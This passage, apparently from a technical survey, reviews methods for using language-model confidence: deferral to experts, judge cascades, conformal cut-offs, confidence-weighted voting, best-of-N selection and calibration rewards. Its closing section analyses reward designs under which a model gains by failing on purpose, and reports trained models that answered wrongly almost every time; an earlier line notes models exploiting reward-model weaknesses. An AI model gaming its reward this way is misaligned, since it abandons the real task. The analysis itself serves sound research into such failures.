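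Two later papers developed the idea. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argue that automating a task means choosing which cases to give to the algorithm, which requires estimates of both algorithmic and human error for each case. Even simple rules for dividing the cases improved results on heavily studied medical applications. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) studied how to train a system to defer. The number of mistakes a system makes changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimise directly, so they derived a smoother substitute. This substitute is "consistent", meaning that minimising it leads to the best rule for deferring, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

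A company that uses a commercial language model over the internet usually can't train it this way. The systems below instead set cut-offs on the models' confidence. They offer statistical guarantees about the answers that aren't sent to an expert, but they don't estimate how well the expert would do on each case.

### "Trust or Escalate"

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two answers from other models is better, because asking people to compare a million pairs would be impractical. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built a system that accepts a judge's verdict only if its confidence, the estimated chance that most people would agree with the verdict, is high enough. Otherwise the system passes the comparison to a stronger judge, and if the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, it abstains. The judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

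To estimate it, the researchers simulate several people. They show the judge five choices that one real annotator made and have it predict that annotator's choice on the new pair. They repeat this with examples from four other annotators and average the probabilities. If the five probabilities for answer A are 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.7 and 0.4, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.75.

The table compares this with other estimates when GPT-4 judged replies from AlpacaEval, a test of chat assistants.

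| Confidence estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Simulated annotators, random choices as examples | 0.113 | 0.705 |
| Simulated annotators, real choices as examples | 0.095 | 0.723 |

The third row is a control in which the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with coin tosses. Most of the improvement remained, so on this test averaging over several prompts helped more than imitating particular people. On a set of summaries, the real choices mattered more, cutting the ECE from 0.079 to 0.039.

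### Setting the cut-off

Jung and colleagues set each judge's cut-off on about 500 pairs that people had already compared. The program starts with a very strict cut-off, such as 0.999, and counts how often people disagreed with the verdicts above it. It uses this count to compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. It then lowers the cut-off step by step, repeats the calculation each time, and keeps the last cut-off before the bound exceeds the permitted rate.

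The bound allows for luck in a small sample. Suppose a developer permits 20% disagreement and accepts a 10% risk that the cut-off is too loose. If people disagreed with 15 of 100 verdicts, the bound for a single judge is about 21%, so the cut-off fails. If they disagreed with 60 of 400, the observed rate is the same but the bound is 17.5%, so the cut-off passes. With several judges, the program divides the 10% risk among them and sets each later judge's cut-off on the pairs that earlier judges left undecided.

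There is at least a 90% chance that the labelled pairs lead to cut-offs at which people agree with at least the target share of the verdicts the system issues. This guarantee holds even if the confidence estimates are poor, but the system then abstains more often.

Jung and colleagues tested the guarantee on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, using some of the pairs to set the cut-offs and the rest to test them.

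| Test set | Target agreement | Coverage | Splits that met the target | Share of verdicts from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
| Chatbot Arena (user conversations) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |
| Auto-J (mixed tasks, ties allowed) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% |

GPT-4 agreed with people on only about 78% of the Chatbot Arena pairs when it judged all of them. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.85 met the target of 85% agreement in just 0.1% of the splits, because GPT-4 was overconfident. Choosing the lowest cut-off at which the observed agreement reached the target, without allowing for chance, met it in 54.4%.

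The cut-offs also worked when the researchers set them on answers from one group of models and tested them on answers from another. On Chatbot Arena, agreement was 85.2% against a target of 85%, although coverage fell to 55.4%. The difference between the two sets of answers was fairly mild, since all the conversations came from the same platform.

At the 85% target, the system would leave about 368,000 of a million pairs undecided. A developer could pass these to people, which the system doesn't do itself, but people would also find them hard. In a sample of 600 conversations, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on the pairs the system judged, compared with 82% on those it declined to judge. A single reviewer would therefore often disagree with the majority on the undecided pairs, and collecting several opinions on each would multiply the work.

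Reusing experts' answers could save them time. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Deferral to Learning* with a strong model in place of the expert, using Jung and colleagues' procedure to set the cut-offs. Their system stores the strong model's approach to each escalated question and shows it to the weak model when a similar question arrives. This cut calls to the strong model by up to 48%. Storing a human expert's advice might also reduce how often the expert is needed, but it would spread any mistakes in that advice.

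### A telecom system with an expert at the end

*Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2025) puts a person at the end of a cascade of two language models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model runs close to the user, at the "edge" of the network, and a 7-billion-parameter model runs in the cloud. Each model's answer has to pass two tests. The knowledge test measures how much the model's confidence varies between slightly different versions of the model or the prompt, and the confidence test uses the average confidence.

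If the edge model fails the knowledge test, it may lack information that the cloud model has, so the question goes to the cloud model. If the edge model passes that test but fails the confidence test, the question may be ambiguous and goes straight to the expert. The expert also gets any question on which the cloud model fails either test.

The main experiment used multiple-choice questions about telecommunications. The target was for the system's answers to differ from the expert's on at most 30% of questions, with 95% confidence. Hou and colleagues set the cut-offs using 100 questions. They don't report what share of questions reached the expert, only that most did when the target was below about 30%.

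This target is weaker than it sounds because it covers all questions, including those the expert answers. If half the questions go to the expert, the models could get 60% of the other half wrong and still meet the target. Jung and colleagues' guarantee covers only the verdicts that the models issue.

So few labelled questions also make the system very cautious. The paper's formula accepts cut-offs only if the observed disagreement is about 15 percentage points below the target, so a 30% target allows at most 14 disagreements in 100 questions. With 1,000 labelled questions, the margin would shrink to about 5 points. Because Hou and colleagues use a small labelled set, their system takes up more of the expert's time.

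The "expert" in the experiment was the benchmark's answer key, which is correct by definition. If a real expert answered 60% of the questions and got a tenth of those wrong, that would add errors on 6% of all questions, and the guarantee would not cover them.

The assumed costs are also unrealistic. Hou and colleagues set the cost of an expert's answer at 10 units, compared with 7 for the cloud model and 1.5 for the edge model. One version of the system prompts each model ten times, which raises the models' costs to 70 and 15 units and makes the expert the cheapest option. The experiment can show that the method for setting cut-offs works, but not how much money such a system would save.

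### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal methods also give a guarantee without assuming that the confidence estimates are calibrated, because they rely on the rank of the scores. Suppose a developer sorts 500 past cases by uncertainty score, from lowest to highest. If a new case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 501 positions below, between and above the old scores. Only 25 of those positions are above the 476th score, so the chance of landing there is 25/501, or just under 5%.

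Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *RouteNLP*, used a conformal method to set cut-offs in a cascade of four models for business tasks, such as extracting contract clauses and answering customers. They used 500 calibration examples for each task and model. They wanted the system to accept a substandard answer in at most 5% of cases. The observed rate was 4.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 6.6%, so the true rate could be slightly above the target. With only 100 calibration examples, the observed rate was 7.2%.

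Even a valid 5% guarantee is an average over cases, so customers with unusual problems can get much worse service. If 90% of requests are routine and 3% of those go wrong, 23% of the unusual ones can go wrong and the overall error rate will still be 5%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply to each request separately.

It also depends on new cases resembling the old ones. When Guo and colleagues tested the system on a different domain, the rate rose to 8.1%. In an eight-week trial at a company's customer-service division, with about 5,000 requests a day, the rate was 4.8% with weekly recalibration. Hou and colleagues show that developers can compensate by tightening the target if they know how far the new cases differ from the calibration data, but developers often won't know this in advance.

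A more basic problem with RouteNLP's guarantee is that the cut-off is based only on answers that met the standard, and is set at the 95th percentile of their uncertainty. By the rank argument, the system escalates about 5% of good answers needlessly, but this doesn't limit how many bad answers it accepts. Suppose a model's answers are bad 30% of the time and its uncertainty is no higher on those. The same cut-off would accept 95% of the bad answers, or 28.5% of all cases. The observed 4.2% is a useful measurement of this system on this data, but the procedure as described doesn't guarantee it.

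RouteNLP escalates only to stronger models, so people's only role in the trial was to audit responses. Two senior customer-service agents reviewed 500 responses and found 2.6% unacceptable, compared with a baseline of 1.8%. At 5,000 requests a day, that is about 130 unacceptable responses instead of 90. Guo and colleagues advise against relying on the system where an unacceptable rate above 3% would be intolerable, unless people review every response.

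### Showing the model's answer to the expert

In the framework of Madras and colleagues, an expert who receives a case makes their own decision. In practice, the expert may also see the model's answer and its confidence. This can help if the model detected something the expert would have missed, but it can lead to over-reliance, in which the expert accepts a wrong answer they would have rejected on their own.

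Showing experts the model's answer is riskier for escalated cases because the model is more likely to be wrong about them. Suppose an expert working alone gets 80% of these cases right and the model gets 40%. If the expert adopts the model's answer in a random quarter of cases, accuracy falls to 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. Showing a low confidence next to the answer might prevent some of this loss, provided the confidence is accurate and the expert takes it into account.

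The deception study by Asad and colleagues suggests that people are more willing to follow a model that is more committed to its answer. But the participants chose between two deceptive responses rather than doing their own jobs, so the result doesn't show how often a doctor or lawyer would be misled.

None of the deferral experiments described here measured real experts' accuracy both with and without seeing the model's answer. The difference affects which cases the model should pass on. In the example, a model with a 75% chance of being right should pass the case to an expert who is right 80% of the time when working alone, but should keep it if seeing the model's answers has lowered the expert's accuracy to 70%.

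## Rejecting low-confidence samples and choosing among the rest

When confidence in an answer is low, a system can sample more answers from the same model instead of passing the question to a larger model or a person. It then uses confidence to decide which answers to keep. Developers use this method, called rejection sampling, to discard low-confidence samples before taking a vote among the rest, to pick the best of N samples, or to filter a model's outputs for training data. An early version, the P(True) filter of 2022, kept only answers with a P(True) above 0.5.

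### Voting

The baseline is majority voting, also known as self-consistency. A program samples many answers to a question, counts how often each one appears and returns the most common. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, Qwen3-8B gets 68% right with one attempt per problem and 82% with a vote over 512 attempts per problem. Those 512 attempts use about 277 million tokens in total across the set.

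Voting helps only if the correct answer is the most common one. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that gives the correct answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 40%. A plain vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. If each correct answer counted twice as much as each wrong one, fewer than 10 samples would be enough. If the model instead gave the wrong answer 60% of the time, drawing more samples would make the plain vote more likely to fail.

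A program cannot determine in advance which answers should count twice, so it has to use confidence as a proxy for correctness. For example, a model might produce five reasoning traces, each a written series of steps ending in an answer.

| Answer | Confidence of each trace | Plain vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9, 0.8 | 2 | 1.7 |

A wins the plain vote and B wins the weighted one. Weighting prevents a mistake if B is correct, but the same numbers can occur when B is a misconception that the model holds confidently, in which case weighting replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Filtering has a stronger effect than weighting, since keeping only the two most confident traces removes every vote for A.

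The evidence that confidence weighting helps reasoning models is weak. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven confidence-weighted voting methods with eight models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations. After correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better than an unweighted vote. Without the correction, five were, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weights almost never changed the answer, and when they did, the new answer was right 56.3% of the time.

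The same study found that training models to reason makes their errors more alike, so wrong answers to a problem are more likely to agree and outvote the correct one. Reasoning models also make fewer errors, which partly offsets this.

### Deep Think with Confidence

Fu and colleagues get better results by discarding traces before the vote. At each position in a trace, they take the k most likely tokens and compute

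Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σ ln Pᵢ(j)

where Pᵢ(j) is the probability of the j-th most likely token. This is the DeepConf score that Gani and colleagues used to study reasoning models. It may seem odd that low probabilities raise the score. But when a model is nearly certain of one token, the runners-up have tiny probabilities, and their logarithms dominate the average. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.005 give a score of 3.3, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.2.

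Averaging confidence over a whole trace can hide a local breakdown in reasoning. Suppose a trace of 20,000 tokens scores 15 everywhere except in a stretch of 2,000 tokens where the reasoning breaks down, which scores 8. The trace averages 14.3, so it ranks above one that scores 14 throughout. Fu and colleagues therefore average the scores over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and score the trace by its lowest window average. The first trace then gets about 8 and the second 14. They also tried the average of the lowest 10% of windows and the average over the last 2,048 tokens, which they call tail confidence.

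The tests covered five open models on four maths competitions and, for some models, GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. In the version that filters finished traces, the program generates 512 traces per question, keeps the most confident 10% or 90%, and takes a vote among them weighted by confidence. The table gives average accuracy over 23 combinations of model and test.

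| Score for each trace | Weighted vote, all traces | Weighted vote, top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the trace | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| Lowest window | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| First 10% of the trace | 83.0% | 81.9% |

The plain vote also averaged 83.0%, so almost all of the gain came from filtering. Weighting alone does little when traces have similar scores. If A's three traces scored 14 each and B's two scored 16 and 15, A would still win by 42 to 31.

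Filtering by the weakest stretch worked better than filtering by the average, but only by half a point. Its advantage was larger in some of the cases where filtering lowered accuracy. For GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT 2025, another competition, filtering by the average cut accuracy from 92.9% to 80.3%, while filtering by the weakest stretch cut it only to 92.0%. The opening of a trace, where the model mostly restates the problem and makes plans, was of little use as a signal.

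The most prominent result is 99.9% for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, using tail confidence and the top 10% of traces, compared with 97.0% for the plain vote. The test has 30 problems, so the gain is less than one problem. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 repetitions, which reduces the effect of chance in drawing traces but not the uncertainty from testing on so few problems.

Filtering also made some results worse. When each trace was scored by its least confident window, keeping the top 10% of traces improved accuracy in 12 of 20 maths settings and reduced it in the other eight, with changes from −4.7 to +9.4 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems on which the most confident traces gave the same wrong answer, as in the harmful version of the A and B example. Keeping the top 90% was much safer but improved accuracy by only 0.2 points on average.

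### Stopping weak traces early

Unlike an average, the lowest-window score can never rise as a trace gets longer. Once a window drops below the cut-off, the finished trace would fail the filter, so the program can stop generating it.

The program first completes 16 traces for the question to set the cut-off. In the stricter version, it chooses a cut-off that about 10% of them pass, or only one or two traces. It then generates more traces, stopping each one if the confidence in its current window falls below the cut-off. It stops sampling when one answer has at least 95% of the weighted vote or the total reaches 512 traces. The next table compares this method with a plain vote over 512 complete traces.

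| Model and test | Plain vote | Top 10% | Tokens saved | Top 90% | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 78% | 86.7% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64% | 70.0% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.5% | 78.1% | 53% | 82.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% | 53% | 80.2% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 85% | 97.0% | 56% |
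| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76% | 93.0% | 32% |

Much of the saving comes from the 95% agreement rule. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, a full vote took 200 million tokens. Stopping weak traces early, without the agreement rule, reduced this to 194 million in the top-90% version and 140 million in the top-10% version. Adding the rule reduced the totals to 88 million and 66 million. A plain vote could also stop once its answers agree, and the confidence scores would save fewer tokens compared with such a vote.

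The method needs the probabilities of about 20 candidate tokens at every position, and a way to interrupt the model mid-reply. Fu and colleagues added this to vLLM, a program for running open models. Developers can't use the method on commercial models that don't return token probabilities.

### Ranking answers to the same question

Taubenfeld and colleagues studied what makes a confidence estimate useful in a vote. They tested nine open models on four reasoning benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, and measured the confidence in each response in several ways. For P(True), they added a prompt of about 20 tokens after the finished response and read the probability of the token "1", meaning "correct".

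They convert each confidence c into a voting weight proportional to exp(c/T), where T is a temperature. A high T makes the weights nearly equal, as in a plain vote, and a T close to zero gives nearly all the weight to the most confident response. This helps because P(True) values for one question are often close together. If the values were used directly as weights, 0.95 and 0.90 would count almost the same, but with a T of 0.05, the first counts 2.7 times as much as the second.

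A weighted vote depends on confidence ranking right responses above wrong ones to the same question, which neither calibration nor an ordinary AUROC measures. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore took pairs of responses to the same question, one right and one wrong, and measured how often the right one had higher confidence, where guessing gives 50%. They also measured how many fewer responses a weighted vote over 10 needs than a plain vote with the same accuracy.

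| Confidence estimate | ECE after rescaling | Right answer ranked higher | Responses saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated of the four confidence estimates saved the least. How well each estimate ranked right answers above wrong ones within a question correctly predicted the order of their savings. Even P(True) ranked the wrong answer higher in more than a third of pairs, but a modest advantage adds up over many votes. A confidence score from 0 to 100 stated by the model would also work with closed models.

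The 46% saving in responses reflects only a small gain in accuracy. With 10 responses each, the weighted vote was about 1% more accurate than the plain vote, in relative terms, but accuracy rises so slowly as a plain vote gets larger that it takes many extra responses to match that gain. Taubenfeld and colleagues averaged over all their models and datasets, which makes small gains easier to detect than testing each combination separately. But the 2026 study found fewer apparent improvements than chance would produce, so the gain may not carry over to newer reasoning models.

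Human reviewers gave some support to the models' confidence rankings. Two doctoral students read 90 responses without knowing the models' confidence or the correct answers, and noted signs of poor reasoning, such as missing calculations. They found these signs in 67% of the responses with low confidence compared with others to the same question, and in 33% of those with high confidence. The researchers had balanced the low-confidence responses between right and wrong answers, so the difference wasn't simply due to more of them being wrong.

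### Picking the single best answer

Two working programs or two essays are rarely identical, so a vote over their text is useless. For such tasks, a developer can score N samples and return the highest-scoring one, which is known as best-of-N selection.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, score a response by how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform, meaning equal for every token in the vocabulary. Their measure, self-certainty, is

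−(1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ ln(V × pᵢ(j))

where n is the number of tokens in the response, V is the size of the vocabulary and pᵢ(j) is the probability of token j at position i. This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.25 each give 0, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.12, and 0.97 with three times 0.01 gives 2.08. The average version of the DeepConf score is almost the same measure, limited to the most likely tokens. Other researchers have used self-certainty as a reward in training.

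An average of token probabilities can favour text that is merely predictable. Kang and colleagues found that this average gave high scores to responses that contained no answer, often because the model had started repeating itself. Self-certainty gave such responses low scores and showed little bias towards long responses.

On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B got 49.1% right with its first usable answer. Choosing the most self-certain of 64 responses raised this to 56.7%, but a majority vote reached 63.4%. Choosing the answer whose responses had the highest average self-certainty was much worse, and its accuracy fell from 46.9% with 8 responses to 32.9% with 64. More samples include more rare answers, and an answer that appears only once can be chosen if that one response has a high score.

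Kang and colleagues combined the two signals by ranking the responses and giving the one at rank r a vote of (N − r + 1)ᵖ. Setting p = 0 gives the plain vote, and a very large p selects the top response. In the A and B example, B's traces rank first and second, so with p = 1 they get 5 + 4 = 9 votes and A's get 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. With p = 0.3, A wins by 3.6 to 3.1. On MATH with 64 responses, p = 1.2 gave 64.1%, slightly better than the plain vote, but p = 2 gave only 60.0%. The best p also changed with the number of responses, so developers would have to tune it on questions with known answers.

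*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found the same order on TriviaQA with 16 samples per question. The most confident answer was right 77.75% of the time, the plain vote 78.59% and the weighted vote 79.05%. A perfect selector would have reached 87.19%, so weighting the votes gave only about a twentieth of the possible improvement over the plain vote.

### Confidence in the final answer only

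Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, score a solution by averaging the probabilities of only the tokens in its final answer. If a solution ends in "24", their method, CRew, uses only the probability the model gave "24" after everything it had already written. This leaves routine words out of the average but can still miss mistakes earlier in the reasoning.

CRew was the best of the methods that needed no training when Qwen2.5-7B generated 16 solutions to each of the 500 problems in MATH500.

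| Score | Best of 16 | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole solution | 55.8% | 79.0% |
| Score written by the model as judge | 64.0% | 78.2% |
| Probability that the model calls the solution correct | 67.4% | 78.8% |
| CRew | 72.2% | 79.2% |

The plain vote got 78.2%, so weighting the votes by CRew added one percentage point, or five problems. When used to pick a single solution, CRew barely improved on the model's ordinary accuracy of 71.2%, and the other scores did worse than no selection.

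### When uncertainty comes early

All the scores so far count uncertainty against a sample wherever it appears. In *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that early uncertainty often means the model is exploring useful options, while late uncertainty means it is still confused.

They divide a trace into uncertain phases. A phase begins at a token with unusually high entropy and ends after two low-entropy tokens in a row. The entropy centroid is the average position of these phases, weighted by their length and divided by the length of the trace. Suppose a trace of 1,000 tokens has a phase of 100 tokens centred on token 200 and another of 50 tokens centred on token 500. The centroid is

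(100 × 200 + 50 × 500) / (150 × 1,000) = 0.30.

If the longer phase were centred on token 800 and the shorter one on token 200, the centroid would be 0.60. The program removes traces with extreme centroids, which are often broken or repetitive, and selects the remaining trace with the lowest centroid.

Over 30 combinations of model and benchmark, this was more accurate than a single sample every time, by 5.3 points on average. It did about as well as majority voting where a program could count the answers. It also worked on code and on agent tasks, in which the model plans and uses tools over many steps. The table shows results on τ²-Bench, a set of agent tasks.

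| Selection method | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 54.9% | 66.1% |
| Highest tail confidence | 53.0% | 32.0% |
| Highest lowest-window confidence | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| Lowest entropy centroid | 65.0% | 73.0% |

A developer who used Fu and colleagues' scores to select agent runs would have done worse than one who took the first run. However, Fu and colleagues designed the scores for an easier task, filtering votes on maths problems.

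*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports that correct traces gain more confidence from beginning to end than wrong ones, and uses this gain in a vote. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains a scorer on how confidence changes over a whole trace, so developers need traces marked as correct or wrong.

### Trained verifiers and reward models

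Developers can also train a separate model to score answers. An outcome reward model scores the finished solution, and a process reward model scores each step. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that well-trained reward models can beat majority voting, while self-certainty alone did not. But reward models often need as many parameters as the model whose answers they score, and they become unreliable on unfamiliar material. The model being scored can also learn to exploit their weaknesses to get high scores.

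Du and colleagues compared CRew with trained reward models on RewardMATH, where each problem has one correct solution and nine wrong ones written by various models. Random guessing would pick the correct one 10% of the time. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, CRew scored 27.1%, better than many of the trained models, several of which scored below 20%. But the best of the trained models, also with 7 billion parameters, scored 37.3%. CRew beat that score only with larger models, reaching 40.2% with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

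A verifier trained for the task can have a much larger advantage. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) used 32 samples per problem and counted only problems with both right and wrong samples. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the verifier chose a wrong answer 3.1% of the time, compared with 24.7% for majority voting. Selecting by the model's own token probabilities was right 76% of the time on one of the paper's two tests and 63% on the other. Countdown doesn't require a trained verifier, though, because a calculator can check whether a solution reaches the target.

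### Filtering training data

Developers often train a model on solutions that another model wrote. Du and colleagues found that when they already knew which solutions were correct, keeping the least confident ones worked better than keeping the most confident ones.

Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write 30 solutions to each problem in the MATH training set and kept only correct ones. They built one training set from the solutions a scoring model was most confident in and another from those it was least confident in, then trained Llama3-8B on each. The model trained on low-confidence solutions did significantly better on MATH500. The result was the same for all three scoring models they tried. They suggest that low-confidence solutions contain more variety.

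This result depends on having an answer key. Without one, a set of low-confidence solutions would contain many mistakes, and a developer would have to rely on high confidence instead of checking the answers. But *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) examined the most confident traces of nine open models and found that selecting by confidence improved the quality of reasoning in some cases and made it worse in others.

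Du and colleagues also used confidence to choose pairs for preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. Each pair had a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, and they chose the pairs with the largest gaps in confidence. After one round, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 71.2% to 75.0%, compared with 73.0% when they chose pairs at random. A second round lowered it to 71.4%, although the model's score for picking out correct solutions on RewardMATH rose from 27.1% to 36.0% after the first round and 38.7% after the second.

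## Rewarding calibrated reports and well-judged abstention

Preference training works from finished solutions, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps writing new answers and receives a reward for each one. Developers can use that reward to shape how often the model is right, how it states its confidence and when it abstains.

The usual way to train a model on questions with known answers is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program compares each answer with the solution and gives it a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Many developers combine RLVR with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws a group of answers to the same question. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with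 a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times, with two lucky guesses, five wrong answers and one "I don't know". If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The lucky guesses then get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six replies get −0.58, so training discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. If the two guesses had also been wrong, all eight rewards would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group. Abstaining can never earn an above-average reward, and the reward doesn't depend on how confident the model sounds.

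### A fixed penalty for wrong answers

The simplest remedy is to add a third reward level. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the confidence-target rule, answering is then worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 0.5. In the group of eight, the average reward falls to −0.375, so the 0 for "I don't know" is now above average and gets an advantage of 0.44.

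Wei and colleagues trained the same models with this reward and with a right-or-wrong reward. Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing lacked this comparison. Under the right-or-wrong reward, abstention quickly fell to almost zero. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, which the models answered either from memory or with retrieved documents. The last column is calculated from the other two.

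| Model and setting | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, from memory | Right or wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 37% |
| Llama3.1-8B, from memory | Three levels | 31.0% | 20.5% | 60% |
| Llama3.1-8B, with documents | Right or wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 52% |
| Llama3.1-8B, with documents | Three levels | 44.4% | 18.8% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | Right or wrong | 28.6% | 70.6% | 29% |
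| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | Three levels | 18.6% | 12.9% | 59% |

The three-level reward removed far more wrong answers than correct ones, so the models weren't abstaining at random. But they lost 6 to 10 percentage points of correct answers. They also didn't follow the 0.5 rule closely. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, Llama answered about 24% of the questions from memory and got only a third of those right.

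A fixed penalty also builds one level of caution into the model. A user who needs 90% reliability can't get it from a model trained for 50%, and can't tell from an abstention whether the model's best guess had a 45% or a 5% chance of being right.

### RLCR: paying for an accurate number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence and make the reward depend on that number. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and ends with a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

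c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the ordinary right-or-wrong reward minus the Brier score.

It might seem that a model could exploit this reward by giving answers that are certain to be wrong, since it could then report zero confidence and be perfectly calibrated. The expected reward shows why this doesn't pay. Let s be the true chance that the answer is correct. The first term is worth s on average, and the expected Brier score is (q − s)² + s(1 − s). Subtracting one from the other leaves

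s² − (q − s)².

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence q equal to s, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then s², which rises with s, so a model that reports its confidence accurately does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, an accurate report gets 0.36 on average and a claim of certainty gets 0.20. A deliberately wrong answer reported with zero confidence gets 0.

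"I don't know" at zero confidence also earns 0, less than any guess with some chance of being right. RLCR therefore still encourages the model to guess, but also to report accurately how likely the guess is to be right. The program that receives the answer has to decide whether to show it.

### When failing on purpose pays

Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score. Suppose the reward is correctness minus a logarithmic penalty, which is −ln q for a correct answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the reported confidence. If an answer has probability s of being correct, reporting q = s is still best, but the expected reward is then s + s ln s + (1 − s) ln(1 − s). At s = 0.6, this is about −0.07, so the model would do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence, for a reward of 0.

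The next table shows the expected reward for an accurate report under three rewards. Wherever a value is negative, deliberate failure pays better.

| Chance of being right | Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | Correctness minus twice the squared error | Correctness minus log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
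| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Damani and colleagues prove in general that, at every stated confidence q, the bonus for a correct answer must be at least as large as the penalty for a correct answer minus the penalty for a wrong one. For the squared error, this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the log penalty, the difference grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no bonus is large enough.

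They tested this on a toy task in which one of five options comes up at random, with unknown and unequal probabilities. The model sees up to five past draws and predicts the next one, or it can give the invalid answer −1 with zero confidence. The model trained with the squared error predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. The one trained with the log penalty answered −1 almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration but 0% accuracy.

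On a realistic set of questions, the log penalty did no such damage, and accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did find deliberate failure on ordinary datasets, with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random. HotpotQA's questions require combining facts from different paragraphs, so they are harder when a needed paragraph is missing.

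| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

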